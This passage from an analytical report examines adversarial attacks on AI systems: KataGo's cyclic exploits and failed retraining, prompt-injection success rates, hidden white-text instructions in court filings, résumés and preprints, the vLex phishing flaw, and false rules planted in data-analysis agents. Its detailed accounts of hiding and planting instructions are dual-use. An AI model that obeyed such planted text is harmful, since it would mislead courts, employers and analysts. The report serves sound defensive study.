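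An adversary could run the same scheme against any service that lets strangers submit material. The adversary could find errors without seeing confidence scores, but would need the scores to tell which errors deserved the higher payment.

### Sorting errors into groups by machine

Software can also look for the pattern. Slice discovery methods take labelled examples and the model's answers to them, and search for groups on which the model does badly. One of the best-known is Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. It first uses a model trained on images and captions to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then groups the images by their content, their correct label and the target model's prediction. A group might consist of images that look alike and that the target model misjudges in the same way. Finally, Domino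 finds the words whose numbers best match the group and uses them to produce a readable description.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings involving photographs, medical images and recordings of signals over time. In each setting, they already knew which group the model handled badly. Domino correctly identified the group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the group's exact name in 35% of the settings where it could attempt a description.

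A 36% success rate is more useful to an attacker, who needs only one blind spot, than to a defender, who needs to find them all. If a model has three blind spots and the method has an independent 36% chance of finding each, it will find at least one 74% of the time and all three only 5% of the time. But the defender has better data. Domino requires a correct label for every image, so an outsider would have to collect and label its own images and then get the target model's prediction for each one.

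Language models can now do some of the work that *Beat the Machine* paid people to do, especially when the target reads text. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences. In one of their methods, a language model writes new versions of an attack, a program tries them on the target, and the language model then improves the most successful ones. Across all their methods, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The result doesn't isolate what the language model contributed, since the other methods included gradients and human attackers, but it shows that testing with a fixed set of attacks can badly underestimate what a persistent search will find.

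This kind of search still depends on feedback. An attacker can use a language model to write a thousand versions of a document in an afternoon, but cannot tell which ones work if the target never responds.

### What access government systems give

The methods need different kinds of access, and the number of queries ranges from a few dozen to more than a million.

| Method | What the outsider must see | Queries in the tests |
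|---|---|---|
| Search for the cheapest input (Lowd and Meek) | Flag or no flag | About 2,050 to learn a small linear model |
| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | Final answer | About 1.2 million per image, far fewer for a rougher result |
| Proxy trained on answers (Papernot and colleagues) | Final answer | 6,400 |
| Solving for the model (Tramèr and colleagues) | Precise scores | 41 for a small logistic regression |
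| Paid search (Attenberg and colleagues) | Final answer and the truth, plus scores to rank errors | At least one for each page tried |
| Slice discovery (Domino) | Predictions and the truth for a whole test set | One for each test image |

A military system that analyses satellite images or intercepted signals gives an enemy none of this. The enemy can prepare attacks on a proxy, as in RAND's experiment, but it can't easily check whether they work on the real system unless it captures a copy of the model. The sceptics are right that lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to attacking systems of this kind.

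Passenger screening gives at most one yes-or-no answer per trip, which is far too slow for training a proxy. Even the two-feature customs model took 26 queries, and a real profile uses features a traveller can't change at will. The cell probing CAPS needed only a handful of flights because it didn't have to learn the profile. An adversary with a modest aim can therefore succeed with much less access than the table suggests.

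Software that a government buys off the shelf is more exposed because an adversary may be able to buy it too. The adversary can then query its own copy as often as it likes without the operator seeing, which is how Skylight Cyber found the weakness in Cylance's antivirus product.

An outsider can also probe a general assistant built on a commercial language model if the model has a public version. A litigant can test each draft of a filing on the public version of a court's model and read the full response, while the court sees only the final draft. But the court's assistant may have different instructions, filters or settings, so it may not respond the same way.

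## Whether retraining removes a known blind spot

BlackBerry had a fix for Cylance's antivirus product three days after Skylight Cyber published a method for bypassing it, and in 2022 contractors retrained American targeting models overnight after the models failed on Ukrainian snow. On this evidence, a developer can remove a blind spot within days of learning about it. The opposing view is that retraining teaches a model to handle only particular examples of an attack, so the adversary can get past it again by varying the attack.

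To find out whether retraining has removed a blind spot, someone has to test the retrained system against a new attack. Few developers publish such tests. The fullest record comes from the board game Go, where researchers and developers attacked and repaired the same program for about two years.

### What adversarial training covers

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training retrains the model on attacks against it:

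minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over the changes δ in S ]

The developer chooses a set of attacks, S. For each training example x with correct label y, a program searches S for the change δ that most increases the model's loss. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on those worst cases and runs the search again, because the adjusted model has different worst cases.

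Retraining a model against a set of attacks may leave it just as vulnerable to attacks outside that set, or more so, because the training objective doesn't include them. Even within the set, robustness is usually not guaranteed, because the search for the worst attack during training may miss it.

Suppose a detector misses 40% of vehicles under snow, 35% of those under netting and 1% of the rest. The developer retrains it on snow until it misses only 2% of snow-covered vehicles. An adversary with a net still escapes 35% of the time, so its best chance of escaping has fallen by only five percentage points. If the developer also retrains the detector on netting and cuts that miss rate to 2%, the adversary's best chance falls to 2%. The benefit of retraining depends on whether it covers the attacks that the adversary can use. RAND's retraining against radar reflectors, for example, covered only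 reflectors at the centre of a vehicle.

### Small changes with a guarantee

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer on a particular input. One common method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the same answer on a share p of noisy copies, where p is more than half, then no change smaller than r can alter the result:

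r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 0.99 into about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The proof works because a small shift in the image barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority. The system estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee is very probable instead of certain.

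The guarantee covers only tiny changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then r is about 1.16. Spread evenly over a colour image 224 pixels square, a change of that size would alter each value by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which already exceeds the guarantee. If the decal that Shrestha and colleagues simulated, 36 pixels square, altered every value beneath it by half the range, the change would measure about 31.

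Other certificates cover patches up to a fixed size, but each still applies only to the kind of change its designers chose. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong, as when the model has already mistaken a lorry for a shed.

### How a poor player beat KataGo

Go has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image, so nobody has a comparable robustness certificate for it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that Go should still be an easy place to build a robust system, because the best programs are far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs already train against an opponent who is trying to win.

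KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search program then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it:

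1. The adversary starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. When it looks ahead, it queries KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers allowed it to send the network any position but not to use the network's parameters, which puts the attack between white-box and black-box.
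3. It begins against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to versions that search further ahead.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then let KataGo pass only when doing so couldn't change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

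The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

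This "cyclic" attack also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo, which was using 4,096 visits and playing well above the best human professionals. KataGo therefore had both weaknesses before the patch, and the researchers discovered the harder one after closing off the easier one. More search helped only a little. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

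The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or about three weeks on 100 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised it to 10%. The adversary is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs.

People can use the tactic without computer assistance. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weakness. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak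 evidence that a system has no serious blind spot.

### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's judgement of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, according to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. With a search of 32 visits, it won all 50 test games.

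Wang and colleagues trained their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, this time against retrained versions of KataGo. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. A developer who stopped testing before this further training would have declared the weakness fixed.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more fully, again training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own continued retraining on cyclic positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board by combining small neighbouring areas, so it might misjudge a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant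 points directly.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
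| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in order to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training in February 2024. By May the researchers had another cyclic adversary that used a bigger ring and won more than half its games.

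Over the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and the separately trained attack in the table won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 visits. But the training made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original version beat the final retrained one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so a defender who wants a larger S would use most of the computing to find attacks.

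The attacker's 78% win rate against the transformer is less damning than it looks, because the attacker had used more than four times as much computing as the defender, most of it inherited from the original adversary. The original adversary's results are stronger evidence of a weakness. It had never played a transformer, yet it won 2.5% of its games against this one, when a player that loses to amateurs should win none. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect that the problem comes from training through self-play.

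In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, explained why the repairs didn't carry over. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, whether the enclosed group can survive, how many empty points each group has left, and much else. Ten such differences with two possibilities each would give 1,024 kinds of position. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has little chance to learn them, and a new adversary needs to find only one or two kinds that KataGo still gets wrong. KataGo seems to have learned how to handle particular rings, whereas a human beginner can learn the general remedy of capturing the stones inside the ring first.

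A later design looks more resistant to attack, but its test was easier. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the estimated probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games the original adversary had already played, and KataGo's own retraining had also done well against that adversary. The networks that Tseng and colleagues beat are now old. KataGo added a much stronger one in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a transformer version released since then. The win rates above may not apply to either, although the 2024 experiments give little reason to expect a new architecture alone to solve the problem.

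The Go results are evidence against the claim that retraining removes a blind spot, but retraining did defeat every fixed attack and make new ones harder to develop. Wang and colleagues thought that much more retraining might eventually make attacks impractical.

### Resistance to prompt injection in 2026

Language models pose the same measurement problem. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, like each new adversary the Go researchers trained. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most published defences against prompt injection fail against such attacks.

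Developers now report resistance to prompt injection in the system cards they release with new models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 puts an attacker's chance of success at 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

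Anthropic built the test with the security firm Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes, which makes it more credible than a purely internal one. TechFeed reports that it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. The attacks appear to be a fixed set, chosen because they work widely, so they wouldn't have been adapted to Opus 5. The test replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

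Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser assistant succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario was a single independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

OpenAI's tests come closer to adaptive ones, though OpenAI ran them itself. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and rewarded it for finding attacks that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August update, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user types the instruction, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For indirect attacks, which matter more for analysis systems, the three versions of GPT-5.6 had average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77%. OpenAI's *Safety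 overview GPT‑6 Astra* claims that new training made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks, but in a jailbreak it is the user who tries to get around the model's rules.

Success rates also depend heavily on the task and on the attacker's persistence. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the success rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

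The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two Claude models on the same test is real progress, whether it came from retraining or something else. But a court can't tell from these figures how safe its assistant is, because a litigant who can test drafts on a public version of the model isn't limited to 15 attempts.

### How long a patch lasts

Suppose an adversary needs a days to find a new weakness after each patch, and the developer then needs d days to notice and fix it. The system is vulnerable for this share of the time:

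d / (a + d)

Skylight Cyber took a week to find the weakness in Cylance's product, and BlackBerry took three days to respond. At that pace, an attacker would have a usable weakness 30% of the time. If the researchers had not disclosed the weakness and it had lasted the six months between routine retrainings, the share would have been 96%. Both figures assume that each new weakness takes as long to find as the last, but in Go, later attacks on a repaired program generally took more effort to find.

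Retraining works best against a narrow, physical attack that changes slowly. If an army needs a year to develop and fit a new kind of camouflage, and its enemy needs a week to collect pictures and retrain its detector, the detector is vulnerable about 2% of the time. The overnight retraining in 2022 was an easy case, since Russia couldn't replace its tanks or change the winter weather in Ukraine. Some physical attacks can change quickly, however. The Russians could replace the tyres they laid on top of their bombers with some other object in an afternoon.

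The best patch in the Go research involved no retraining. Wang and colleagues could state exactly when KataGo should not pass, so their rule covered every version of that attack. Nobody has written such a rule for attacks that use rings of stones, or for planted instructions, which an attacker can reword in minutes while the model stays the same for weeks. An agency that can't wait for a rule can use containment designs to limit what a planted instruction does if it succeeds.

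## Hidden instructions in documents that institutions read with AI

People with a stake in the result now use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Lawyers, litigants, job applicants and academics have all hidden text meant for AI systems in documents they submitted to institutions. In the two best-documented court cases, the hidden instruction fooled nobody. But successful instructions are less likely to come to light than failed ones, so others could have succeeded with little trace in the public record.

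### Why a model reads text that people can't see

A PDF file stores the characters on each page together with directions for drawing them, such as their colour, size and position. White characters on a white page look like blank paper to a human reader. Sagin explains in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the bar association of the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, that most AI systems extract the characters directly from the file instead of looking at the drawn page. A sentence hidden in white therefore reaches the model as ordinary text, mixed in with the visible sentences. Anyone can see roughly what the model receives by copying a whole page and pasting it into a plain text editor.

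White text is the simplest way to hide an instruction. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note to judges from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, lists others, including transparent text, zero-width characters and comments in a file's metadata. It also lists places where a person could read the instruction but probably won't, such as picture captions and the end of a long document.

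A system could avoid reading invisible text by converting each page to an image and recognising the letters in it. Sagin says few systems do this when the file already contains text. This method would also not protect against an instruction in a caption.

A model may follow an instruction hidden in a document because developers train it to follow instructions and it has no built-in way to tell them from data.

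### A labour claim in Parauapebas

In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on a machine operator's claim against a farm for overtime and other payments. The opening petition contained a sentence in white type that instructed any AI system to answer the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other commands the system received.

The court used Galileu, a generative AI system that helps labour judges across Brazil analyse filings and draft rulings. According to the tribunal's account in Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the passage, and the judge ruled after a human check. He fined the operator's two lawyers about R$84,250, 10% of the claim and half the legal maximum, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter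 vantagem*. In passages that Sagin quotes, the judge held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the command, whether or not it had any effect.

The lawyers deny trying to influence the judge. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said the command concerned the defence, which other lawyers write. The wording supports their account, since in a Brazilian lawsuit the defendant answers the petition and challenges its documents. One of the two also says she had no access to the case file before the ruling. The judge thought the command could affect AI used by the opposing party or the court itself, and a court AI assistant that obeyed it might well have produced a worse draft.

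The farm never answered the claim, so there was no defence to weaken. But if the lawyers were targeting the other side, Galileu's filter inside the court would not protect a defence lawyer who uploaded the same petition to a commercial assistant. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, suggests that the opposing solicitor is a more likely target than the judge, because solicitors constantly load other people's documents into AI tools. He worries less about old documents, because most of the people who wrote them did so before any dispute and had no reason to address a reviewer's software.

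### A motion that no AI read

Matthew Elliott, representing himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court with tiny white text at the top and bottom, asking any AI system that reviewed it to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the motion on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*). In his decision, Spader described the text as invisible to people but "fully legible to any software that reads the document’s text" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

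Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, and Elliott hid more messages in his next filings, according to an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq. On 6 August Spader required him to file on paper and in person from then on. Connecticut's courts don't run AI on filings, so the instructions could not have worked there, and Spader punished the attempt itself. He also pointed out a gap in the state's rules, which since June have required people to verify what their own AI tools produce but don't cover someone who manipulates what other people's tools read.

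Elliott had no sign that any AI would read his motion. But adding a few sentences took almost no effort, so the attempt could be worthwhile even if it was unlikely to work.

More cases followed in Brazil. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer R$32,800 for putting hidden commands in a petition (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026), and an appeal judge refused to suspend the fine (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026). In Rondônia, the bar association suspended a lawyer while it investigated similar allegations (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). On 1 October, Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"* (2026) reported that Supreme Federal Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer for trying to manipulate the court's own system.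 The lawyer represented a defendant in the cases over the riots of 8 January 2023.

### The flaw in vLex's assistant

These litigants could at most have slanted a summary or a draft. Hidden text can do more when other software acts on what the model writes. In December 2025, researchers at PromptArmor tested Vincent, the AI assistant in vLex, a legal platform used by law firms, bar associations and governments. According to the Jones Walker article, the researchers hid text disguised as a witness's words in a document. When a user asked Vincent for direct quotations from the document, its answer included the attacker's web address. The platform then displayed a false login page over the conversation, which would have sent anything the user typed there to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

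The user had asked for quotations and got one, so Vincent hardly had to disobey anyone. The software that displayed the quotation caused the damage. A model that followed no hidden commands might still have copied the false quotation.

Jones Walker concludes that the danger depends on whether anything screens a document before the model reads it, and on what the software may do with the output. The Connecticut case involved no model, Galileu had a filter, and vLex's Vincent had a model without an effective filter. The firm therefore considers the courtroom attempts much less dangerous than the vLex flaw. That seems right for the risk to passwords, but the vLex flaw was also easier to repair. A developer can block web content from all of a program's answers, but a slanted summary has nothing in it that a program can recognise as forbidden.

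### Screening a filing before the model reads it

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, makes a similar distinction in Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026). An output filter works against leaks, because its developers can list in advance what must not appear, such as passwords or sealed information. It can also stop a summarising tool from producing the phrases with which a judge grants a claim. But a summary can look impartial even after a hidden instruction has distorted it. The Council therefore wants courts to begin with the document:

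1. Software extracts the text together with its size, colour, contrast, position and layer.
2. It separates the text that a reader would normally see from anything suspicious.
3. The model receives the visible text, which the system still labels as untrusted.
4. The system keeps the suspicious passage, records where it was and why it was set aside, and notes the discovery in the case file.

The last step matters because a filter that deletes hidden text without reporting it also destroys the evidence that someone tried to manipulate the court. The Council recommends these measures but does not require them, and it advises courts to introduce them gradually, starting with the most exposed systems.

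Sagin doubted that court systems generally had such filters and thought they relied mainly on human review and logs. Some courts have since begun to look for hidden instructions. According to the *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026) of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the court was already using its AI computers to analyse prompt injection by August.

Screening has to allow for legitimate hidden text. Many scanned documents have an invisible layer of text over each page image so that people can search them. A filter that removed all invisible text would leave the model with nothing to read in these documents. A better filter would compare the invisible layer with the words in the image and set aside only the text that doesn't match.

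Screening for hidden text also can't stop an instruction that is visible but easy to overlook, because the software would have to interpret each sentence to detect it. Smith reports that the AI providers he consulted treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can certify a document as free of planted instructions.

The Minas Gerais note offers judges a simpler measure, a standard paragraph to add to their own requests to the model. The paragraph tells the model to ignore and report any instructions in the case file, then to draft a section that condemns the party responsible and fines it the maximum. The second instruction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the note, which says that judges must never delegate the weighing of facts to AI and must warn a party before imposing this kind of fine. It could also punish the wrong person because, as Smith points out, a lawyer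 may pass on a client's document without knowing that it contains hidden text.

### Résumés and peer review

Hidden text doesn't have to contain a command. Another article on Mondaq, written for employers, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text intended to manipulate AI. More than 90% of those résumés used it to plant false information instead of giving the software an instruction. Applicants invented skills, jobs and qualifications, or copied the job description in invisible type.

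By these figures, about 2,000 résumés contained hidden text, and fewer than 200 contained a command, or less than one in 1,000 of all the résumés. The other 1,800 or so might have worked without any language model, because copying the job description would also help an applicant against older software that only counts matching words.

Training a model to ignore instructions in documents wouldn't help against a résumé that claims a false qualification in hidden text, because the claim isn't an instruction. Removing the hidden text would help, but the applicant could then put the same lie in visible text, where only a check with the university or former employer would expose it. One advantage of hiding the lie, for the applicant, is that the interviewer won't see it and ask about it.

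In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that academics from 14 institutions in eight countries had hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The instructions asked AI systems for favourable reviews. One co-author defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules, much as the lawyers in Parauapebas said they were protecting their client from AI. The defence isn't convincing, because an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could have asked the AI to include an odd but neutral phrase in its review. That would have revealed the use of AI without improving the paper's chances.

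### A planted rule in company data

Wang and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of planted information, on six systems, four of them open-source. One of the six, Databricks's data assistant, resisted hijacking but often treated false evidence as true. The researchers considered two kinds of adversary. An insider can type requests to the system and see its answers. An outsider, such as a supplier, controls only the data it uploads, so it plants information there and waits for an honest analyst to ask an ordinary question.

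Suppose a company's database records revenue of $10 million, with a note on the revenue column to use the amounts as stored. A supplier's file, uploaded with its usual paperwork, contains a rule to multiply all revenue by 1.5. When an analyst asks for total revenue, the system finds both rules, has no way to decide which takes priority, follows the one in the file and reports $15 million. The false rule is in plain view and looks like ordinary accounting guidance.

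The researchers measured how close each answer came to the attacker's target:

relative error = |v − v*| / v*

Here v is the figure the system reports and v* is the attacker's target. An answer of $15 million has an error of zero, and the correct answer of $10 million has an error of 33%. The researchers counted an error of 10% or less as a success. This table gives the success rates of the four techniques that plant misleading information, each tried 25 times.

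| System | False fact in a database field | False fact in a file the system converts | False rule in a document that contradicts the database | Forged policy that looks newer or fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| LAMBDA | 8% | 24% | 16% | 44% |
| DB-GPT | 16% | 20% | 52% | 36% |
| DeepAnalyze | 40% | 76% | 100% | 68% |
| Databricks | 24% | 44% | 80% | 80% |
| BigQuery | 8% | Not tested | 84% | 88% |

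DataInterpreter's figures were low because it performed poorly, often failing to connect to the database at all. False facts in database fields were the least effective, partly because the systems often didn't read those fields. An outsider therefore has a better chance with a document that the system will consult.

The 10% threshold could overstate an attacker's success when the attacker wanted only a small change. If the target were $10.8 million, the correct answer would be about 7% away and would count as a success. But when the researchers tightened the threshold to 1%, the false rule in a document still succeeded every time against DeepAnalyze and 44% of the time against DB-GPT. Only LAMBDA's success rate fell sharply, from 16% to 4%.

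Switching to a better model helped more against the false rule than against the forged policy. DB-GPT originally ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the false rule's success rate fell from 52% to between 8% and 12%. The forged policy succeeded 36% of the time with DeepSeek, 44% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and 28% with the OpenAI and Google models.

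The study describes 14 techniques based on eight weaknesses. Two of the weaknesses concern evidence: the systems have no rule for choosing between conflicting sources, and they don't check where material came from. Another three waste computing power, because a system may run an extremely demanding query, chain queries without limit, or get stuck reconciling two programs that handle the same sum differently. On Databricks, about four-fifths of attempts to trigger pointless searches succeeded.

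The remaining weaknesses concern security rules. A system may stop following its rules during a long session, or use a shared account that can read data the user isn't allowed to see. It may also give several individually harmless answers that together reveal a secret. For example, an insider can ask for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without a region that has only one taxpayer, and subtract to find what that taxpayer paid.

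Going by their descriptions, only six of the 14 techniques can be carried out with planted material alone. The rest require someone who can give the system requests. An outsider who can only plant material also gets no feedback, because they never see the analyst's answer. But the researchers wrote all their attacks in advance and didn't adjust them after seeing the results, so an adversary who could practise on a similar system might do better.

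Wang and colleagues propose that systems rank sources by authority, check how many resources a query would use before running it, and track what they disclose over a whole session. They didn't test these defences. Ranking wouldn't help if the supplier's file were the only source, as it might be for the supplier's own safety record.

### How often it happens and how often it works

Court rulings are a poor guide to how skilful attackers are. Suppose that litigants hide instructions in 100 filings, 80 of them crude and 20 skilful, and that courts notice half of the crude ones and 5% of the skilful ones. The public would hear of 41 cases, only one of them skilful, and could wrongly conclude that almost all attackers were incompetent.

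The rulings don't show how often hidden instructions succeed either. If a court's AI assistant had followed one and the judge had relied on the draft without noticing, there would be no ruling about it. The run of Brazilian cases since May doesn't prove that attempts are increasing, because courts also started looking harder after Parauapebas. IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 61/2026 Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2026), from a national lawyers' institute, does describe a growing number of attempts.

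The penalties suggest why detection matters so much. Suppose that a lawyer earns 30% of whatever the client wins, and that a court which finds a hidden instruction fines the lawyer 10% of the claim. If d is the chance of discovery and r is the rise in the expected award as a share of the claim, the instruction pays when:

0.3 × r > 0.1 × d

r has to exceed about 17% of the claim if courts find half of all hidden instructions, but only 1.7% if they find one in 20. This calculation omits suspension from practice, which probably deters lawyers more than the fine does but didn't apply to Elliott, who had no licence.

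The résumé study is better evidence of how common hidden text is than the court cases, because it counted hidden text across a large collection, while the court cases include only text that someone noticed. However, its 1% figure applies to job applicants, who risk much less than lawyers do, and it doesn't show how many of them got an interview because of the hidden text.

Courts could make a similar count. Sagin says that any audit would easily find hidden text in Codex, a national store that held some 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023. Finding it may be harder than he thinks, because plain text doesn't record which words were white. Auditors could search for sentences addressed to an AI, but they would have to check the original files to find planted facts.

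Checking a fairly small random sample of filings would be enough to estimate how common manipulative hidden text is. If 3,000 randomly chosen filings contained none, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. To measure how often the hidden text changes its assistant's output, a court could run the assistant on each affected filing with and without that text. The National Council of Justice recommends that courts record the model version, instructions and settings behind any suspicious output, partly so that they can repeat the processing under controlled conditions.

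## Material planted in the open sources that analysts' tools search

Many AI analysis systems search the web or commercial databases, so an adversary can mislead them without sending them anything. The adversary can publish false material where they search and wait for someone to ask about it. The material only has to look like an ordinary report and doesn't need a hidden command like the ones in the Brazilian court filings.

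Planted material can reach a model through retrieval or training. In retrieval, a tool runs a search when a user asks a question and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. A page that an adversary publishes can change answers the same day, but it stops working once the operator blocks it. In training, a developer collects the page along with billions of others, and the model learns some of what it contains. This takes months, and blocking the page afterwards has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

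### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which so little reliable material exists that planted material dominates search results. Suppose an adversary publishes 40 copies of a false story, and a tool reads ten random pages on the subject. If there are also 4,000 reliable pages, the tool will usually read none of the copies, but if there are only five, about nine of the ten pages it reads will be copies. A search engine that ranks pages by reliability would do better, though even a perfect one would have to fill five of the ten places with copies when only five reliable pages exist.

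An adversary can create a data void by inventing a story, such as one about a secret laboratory. No newspaper will have covered it, so at first the adversary's pages are the only ones on the subject. Fact-checkers may fill the void later if they notice the story.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to fill the web with planted material is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. The French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The network published 3.6 million articles that year.

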